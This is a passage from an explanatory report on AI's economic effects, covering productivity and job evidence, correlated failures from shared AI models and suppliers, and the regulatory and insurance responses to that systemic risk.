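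In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht criticises a different scenario of collapsing demand, by Citrini, because it stops after the first step. Companies cut staff and spending falls, but the scenario leaves out what happens to the price of the services those people provided and how much more of them customers would buy. This objection applies less to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model because prices adjust in it. The economist Bharat Chandar writes in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that forecasts of AI's effect on work, including his own, usually hold everything else equal, although other things are certain to change.

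Firms may not be using AI mainly to replace people. American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) said their productivity gains came mostly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Executives have reasons to prefer that description, but if it is accurate, the spending lost to layoffs is still small.

### Whether sectors are advancing together

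A new model becomes available to every sector on the same day, but some sectors, such as finance, use AI far more than others. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that most American firms use AI only lightly or not at all.

Firms that use AI are also at different stages. In July, Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, described three groups in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Some firms are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI. Most have not yet used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Economists call this pattern, in which a new technology lowers productivity before raising it, a J-curve.

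Investment has been even less balanced. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Private investment in everything else has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction spending outside data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22%. Part of this may be a side effect of the boom. When data centres add to demand in an economy already at full employment, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which discourages other kinds of building.

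AI capability is currently spreading across sectors at the same time, but its use and the investment behind it are spreading unevenly. Displaced workers therefore have more sectors to move to than they would if automation were simultaneous, but the economy misses most of the extra gains from sectors advancing together. The gap between sectors could close quickly if suppliers built capable AI into the accounting, scheduling and sales software that slower sectors already use.

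### What the productivity figures show

Furman estimates that the data centre boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards American output. Including the consumer spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower as a result. Seven companies accounted for about two fifths of the increase in the stock market's value since ChatGPT's launch, so the share gains depend heavily on a few firms. If the boom and the share gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

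These figures measure demand, or what people spend because of AI, and exclude any productivity gains from it. Furman thinks there is a small effect on productivity, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, and notes in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses and deals poorly with complex shocks to several sectors, supply chains and the financial system. The model is therefore poorly suited to detecting any extra gain from many sectors advancing together.

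The case for a larger effect was stronger at the start of the year. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the argument that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 because firms were starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas had written that the gains found in studies of individual tasks and firms were not yet visible in national figures, but in March, after a large upward revision to the official data, he came to think they were.

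Most later assessments are more cautious. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, attribute the rise in productivity growth mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) finds limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment, although financial markets have responded strongly. Executives in the study by Baslandze and colleagues perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' figures showed.

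In the Yicai article, Furman and Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagreed about the same data. Furman put average growth in labour productivity at 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total, less than a twentieth of the increase. Mihov found that the growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, a broader measure of how much the same workers and equipment produce. He calculated that this measure fell in 2026.

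Hulten's theorem and the weak-link model would both predict a small national effect from light, uneven use of AI, so we can't use that effect to judge which of them better describes what would happen if use became deep everywhere. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

### What has happened to jobs

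The best-known evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to replace work, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

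By August 2026 the employment gap for young workers had grown to 19%, but the updated study still found no widespread displacement (Smith, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). The gap measures a relative decline, so part of it can come from growth in less exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs had grown by 5%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in exposed jobs had fallen by about 15%.

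French data suggest that employers adjust more by reducing hiring than by dismissing workers. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Other researchers have looked for an effect and found none. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the main American household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They expected any effect to show up then, because many new graduates look for work in summer and AI use had become common. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates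 or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. The only possible sign of an effect was some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

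These results can all be correct. Young people who would once have become programmers or customer service agents may have taken less exposed jobs, which would explain the gap in the payroll records without a rise in unemployment. If so, young people can still find work in other occupations, though some may be earning less than they would have in their first choice. A household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a small increase in their unemployment.

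Displaced workers may find it harder to get new jobs than low unemployment suggests. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in February, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that American job creation had been near zero over the previous year. Unemployment stayed low because the labour force had hardly grown either. Furman saw the job market stabilising and improving by July, but if many sectors had laid off workers at once in a year like 2025, those workers would have found few employers adding jobs.

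## Ways to reduce the links and what they cost

Staggering AI adoption across sectors would keep displaced workers from competing for the same few openings, but it would also delay the gains from sectors advancing together. The links that make errors and outages coincide are easier to address one at a time. For instance, a hospital can stop depending on a single supplier without using less AI.

### What each remedy can cut

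A remedy that cuts one link may do nothing about another:

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | The first supplier's outages, price rises and withdrawal | Errors that both models make, and failures in a cloud they share | Another contract, and software that works with both |
| Staged updates | A bad release that reaches everyone at once | Faults too rare to appear in the first stage | Repairs arrive later |
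| Manual fallback | Any AI outage, whatever its cause | Wrong answers that nobody notices | More trained staff than a normal day requires |
| A simpler model that shares no parts with the main one | Outages and faults in the main model | Errors in the data that both use | Lower accuracy |
| Joint-error testing | Nothing by itself | Every link it finds | Running all the models on the same cases |

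Lenders and employers can also leave some decisions to chance, which makes rejection everywhere less likely without making any model more accurate.

Adding a second supplier greatly reduces downtime, unless both suppliers depend on the same data centre or network. It reduces errors much less. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors in different models' résumé ratings. At that correlation, averaging two models' ratings reduces the variance of the error by 17.5%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent.

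A second supplier may be selling the same model under another name. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) considers an insurer that uses a foundation model to turn claim notes and photographs into numbers for its own loss estimates. If the model misrepresents a type of building, a product from another vendor may repeat the mistake. Blier-Wong therefore recommends a fallback that doesn't use the foundation model, such as a conventional loss model based only on the insurer's structured records. Its estimates may be cruder because it ignores the notes and photographs, but it can't inherit the foundation model's errors.

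**Staged updates** work best against obvious faults. If an update crashes every computer that installs it, and the supplier sends it to ten of its 1,000 customers and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, the crash will affect ten firms instead of 1,000. A subtler fault can pass through the first stage. Suppose an update makes a model drop a negation in one document out of 5,000, and each of the ten firms processes 100 documents a day. Together they will get about one faulty document every five days. If readers catch one fault in ten, the supplier can expect its first complaint after about seven weeks, and few suppliers would hold back a release for that long. When the update repairs a security flaw, delay also leaves the remaining customers exposed for longer.

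Customers can do some of this testing themselves. Blier-Wong advises insurers to run the old and new versions on the same inputs before they switch. The test may show that a better model still causes trouble, because its numbers no longer have the meaning the insurer's software was built to handle. But a supplier can change settings, such as how much computation a model uses for each answer, without changing the version name. A customer who doesn't learn of the change has no reason to test again.

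Manual fallback depends on how many people still know the work. Suppose an insurer once needed 100 people to handle 1,000 claims a day, and now needs 40 with AI. During a five-day outage, those 40 can process 400 claims a day if they work as fast as staff did before AI, which leaves a backlog of 3,000. If the insurer can handle 1,100 claims a day once the AI returns, it needs 30 working days to catch up. If the staff are out of practice and work at half the old speed, the backlog is 4,000 and takes 40 days to clear. Hiring temporary staff would help one insurer, but not if every insurer needs them in the same week.

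Joint-error testing can show which of these precautions are worth taking. Blier-Wong proposes an experiment that compares insurers' loss predictions under two conditions, one in which they share a pretrained model and one in which each uses a separately trained model. The properties, storms, claims data and later calculations stay the same, so any extra correlation comes from the shared model. Researchers would then let each insurer adapt the model to its own claims and measure how much of the correlation remained. The test would not make anyone's predictions more independent, but an insurer could use it to find out that its backup is useless before having to rely on it.

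### Who pays for a simultaneous failure

Even a firm that knows about the links may not buy enough protection. When it decides whether to buy a backup, it compares the cost with its own losses and ignores how its failure would make other firms' failures worse. Economists call this effect an externality.

Suppose 1,000 firms share a model that fails for one day a year. Help is scarce on that day, so each failing firm loses $10 for every firm that fails, itself included. If all 1,000 fail, each loses $10,000. A backup that always works costs $15,000 a year. No firm buys one, because it would spend $15,000 to save $10,000. But the first backup would also save each of the other 999 firms $10, for a total benefit of $19,990.

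The firms' combined cost of losses and backups is lowest when 250 of them have a backup. The other 750 then lose $7,500 each, and the combined cost falls from $10 million to about $9.4 million. No firm wants to be one of the 250, because a backup costs twice what each of the other firms loses. A subsidy of $7,500 per backup would solve the problem in this example. Setting the subsidy in practice would require knowing how fast harm grows with the number of failures. If each firm's loss didn't depend on how many others failed, one firm's backup wouldn't help the others, and there would be no reason for a subsidy unless the failures also harmed other people, such as patients.

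Cecchetti and colleagues apply the general idea to AI in their December 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board. The report gives their views, not the board's official position. They compare AI's external costs to pollution, which taxes and regulation can discourage by charging whoever causes it. They list lost jobs, misuse of data, international tensions and energy use among these costs. They treat shared models and suppliers mainly as sources of systemic risk, and trace part of the problem to market failures. For example, the high fixed cost of building a model keeps competitors out, and customers know much less about a model than its developer does.

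They think financial regulators' existing tools will probably be enough if regulators adjust them. In a later policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues call changes to capital and liquidity requirements the most pressing task. Their main proposals are:

- Banks would hold more capital against operational failures and cyberattacks, and more cash or easily sold assets against faster withdrawals. Supervisors could demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI imprudently.
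- Exchanges would use circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far, more often and in more markets.
- Central banks would check whether they can lend quickly enough, and to a wide enough range of institutions, in a faster crisis.
- Sellers of financial products would have to disclose how they use AI.
- AI suppliers would have a financial stake in the results ("skin in the game"), and institutions would have to show that they understand the AI they use.
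- Supervisors would get more staff and computing power, and countries would pool some of this work.

Most of these measures limit the damage from a failure without making failures less correlated. Extra capital is useful against a common shock because it can protect banks even when all of them are hit. In the earlier example, each of the ten banks could absorb a loss of $10 million. Raising that amount to $15 million would let all ten survive a shared AI fault that caused each of them a $15 million loss. A circuit breaker can interrupt a chain of sales, though Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that prices become much more volatile as they approach the limit. Badly designed limits could also drive trading to other countries.

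Giving suppliers a financial stake in the harm their AI causes comes closest to correcting the externality. A firm counts only its own loss, but a supplier that had to compensate all 1,000 firms would count the whole $10 million when it decided how carefully to test an update. Cecchetti and colleagues note that this requires clear legal responsibility for harm caused by AI, which doesn't yet exist. The supplier would also need to be able to pay. The proposed capital charge for imprudent use would not apply to a bank that managed its model carefully, even if every other bank used the same model.

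Cecchetti and colleagues accept that recalibration may not be enough to deal with concentrated suppliers and similar models, which could require fundamental changes to financial regulation. Blier-Wong notes that in 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named dependence on outside suppliers and correlated responses as channels of financial risk. In October 2025 the board reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and had gaps in their data. Authorities would need that missing data to impose a charge on shared dependence.

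### Oversight of critical suppliers

Financial regulators usually supervise banks and insurers and leave them to manage their own suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also lets regulators deal directly with suppliers that many institutions depend on. The first annual report under the act attributed about a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

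The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities decide which suppliers are critical, based on how important each supplier is to the financial system, what activities it supports and what alternatives exist. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) also lists IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services. The authority overseeing a supplier can demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, and suppliers can be fined in some circumstances. Banks and insurers remain responsible for their own contracts and contingency plans.

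Specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but that the officials set no date.

A 2023 law lets Britain's Treasury designate critical suppliers. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can then oversee them and enforce rules on their resilience, according to Katten's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The regulators' reason was that a failure at one of them could affect many firms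 or markets at once, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Designated suppliers must follow rules on subjects including governance, risk management and their own supply chains.

None of the four is a specialist AI developer. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. British and EU regulators agreed that month to cooperate on overseeing suppliers, which is useful because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both the UK and EU lists.

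Extending oversight to developers could reveal links that customers can't see. Claude and Grok probably failed together in September 2026 because both used a data centre in Memphis. An overseer with authority over both developers could have asked beforehand where they ran their models, then told banks that Claude and Grok were poor backups for each other.

Oversight can also make a shared supplier more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of firms that depend on that supplier. The number could rise if banks treated designation as a mark of quality. Cecchetti and colleagues add that DORA is meant to keep suppliers resilient but doesn't address the systemic risks they create. A model could satisfy rules about outages and still misjudge the same borrowers at every bank.

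Some of the companies designated under DORA are EU subsidiaries, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A hospital benefits if its cloud provider becomes more reliable to satisfy bank regulators, but both regimes exist to protect finance, so neither covers a supplier that is critical only to hospitals.

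### Insurance as a test of independence

Insurers have a financial interest in knowing whether AI failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. It can expect to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of paying more than $30 million in a year is less than one in a million. Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a model they all use. The insurer will still pay about $10 million a year on average, but about once in 200 years the model will fail at every firm and the insurer will owe $1 billion.

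An insurer could see many years of ordinary claims without learning which situation it is in. According to Asia Insurance Review, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance specialist Armilla argue that loss histories and other standard tools become unreliable for systemic AI risk. They question whether insurers can adapt existing methods or need entirely new ones. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the build-up of many claims from one cause. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) identifies growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a source of this risk.

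The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen concluded in *The AI Resilience Challenge* (23 November 2026) that businesses with several AI providers can still fail together, through either concentration risk or correlation risk. They also warned that errors have greater consequences when AI agents carry out transactions without a person's approval. They interviewed 50 experts between July and September, 36 of them Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

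Zurich and the university recommend that firms map the models, data and infrastructure behind each process. An insurer could use such a map to see that seemingly unrelated customers, such as a hospital and a construction company, have the same weakness. The study identifies exposures but does not measure how often systems fail together or how much those failures cost. Nearly three quarters of the interviewees work for one insurer, so the study is best read as evidence of what that insurer's managers worry about.

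Insurers can protect themselves by limiting what they pay. If the insurer in the example capped AI claims at $50,000 per firm, a shared failure would cost it $50 million instead of $1 billion. Each firm would have to cover the other $950,000 itself, while the other 999 were also short of money. Some insurers may prefer to exclude the risk altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company. Insurers don't have to use the wording, so its existence doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.

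A broad exclusion is also weak evidence that insurers think AI failures are correlated, because they might exclude any new risk with too little history to price. Limits on how many customers they cover on any one model, or lower premiums for firms that use an unusual one, would be stronger evidence. Lower premiums would also correct part of the externality. An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms bears their joint loss, so it has a reason to reward a firm for using a different model, even though the firm has no reason of its own to use one.

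However, selling insurance can concentrate the risk. Cecchetti and colleagues expect that if the law made AI suppliers liable for harm, some insurers would be tempted to sell them protection. They want authorities to make sure that these commitments don't become large and concentrated in a few companies.

Blier-Wong points out that insurers using the same foundation model may also misjudge risks together, because one error can enter all their estimates. Correcting the error can cause trouble too, for example if a new version raises the estimated flood risk in one region and many insurers reduce cover there at once. He cautions that insurers sharing a model won't necessarily make the same decisions, because they cover different properties and make their own calculations from the model's output.

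### The case against forced diversity

If shared models are a danger, a regulator could require firms to use different ones, but some firms would then get a worse model. Suppose 1,000 firms share a model that fails on 0.5% of days, and a regulator moves half of them to one that fails on 1%. Expected failures rise from 5 to 7.5 a day. If the two models fail independently and harm grows with the square of the number of failures in a day, expected harm still falls by about a quarter, from 5,000 to 3,775. But if the weaker model also fails on half of the days when the better one does, expected harm stays at 5,000 even though there are 50% more failures.

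The regulator would therefore need to know how far the models' failures overlap before imposing the rule. The evidence on errors suggests these failures often overlap a lot. Combining models also doesn't necessarily make up for using weaker ones, as Nogueira and colleagues found with AI-written programs.

Diversity also costs money. In the externality example, 250 backups reduced the total cost, but requiring all 1,000 firms to have one would cost $15 million to prevent $10 million of harm. A large bank can spread the cost of testing a second model over millions of customers, while a small clinic has to spread much the same cost over far fewer patients. A universal rule could therefore favour large organisations or lead small ones to give up AI.

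Each extra system is another thing to secure. A firm with two suppliers loses service only if both fail, but an attacker who wants its records may need to break into only one. If each supplier has a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes the firm's data, using both raises the firm's risk to almost 4%. Keeping the most sensitive records away from the backup supplier would reduce this risk, but the backup could then do less work.

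Firms that use different models also give up shared repairs and, as Blier-Wong notes, the chance to spread the cost of developing one model across all its users.

These costs are easier to justify where simultaneous failure does the most harm. If three hospitals in a city use the same records software, requiring one to keep a working alternative would leave somewhere to send ambulances during an outage. The city could split the expense among all three, since the other two hospitals' patients would also benefit. Firms that use AI to draft advertisements can all use the best model, because a simultaneous failure there would do much less harm.
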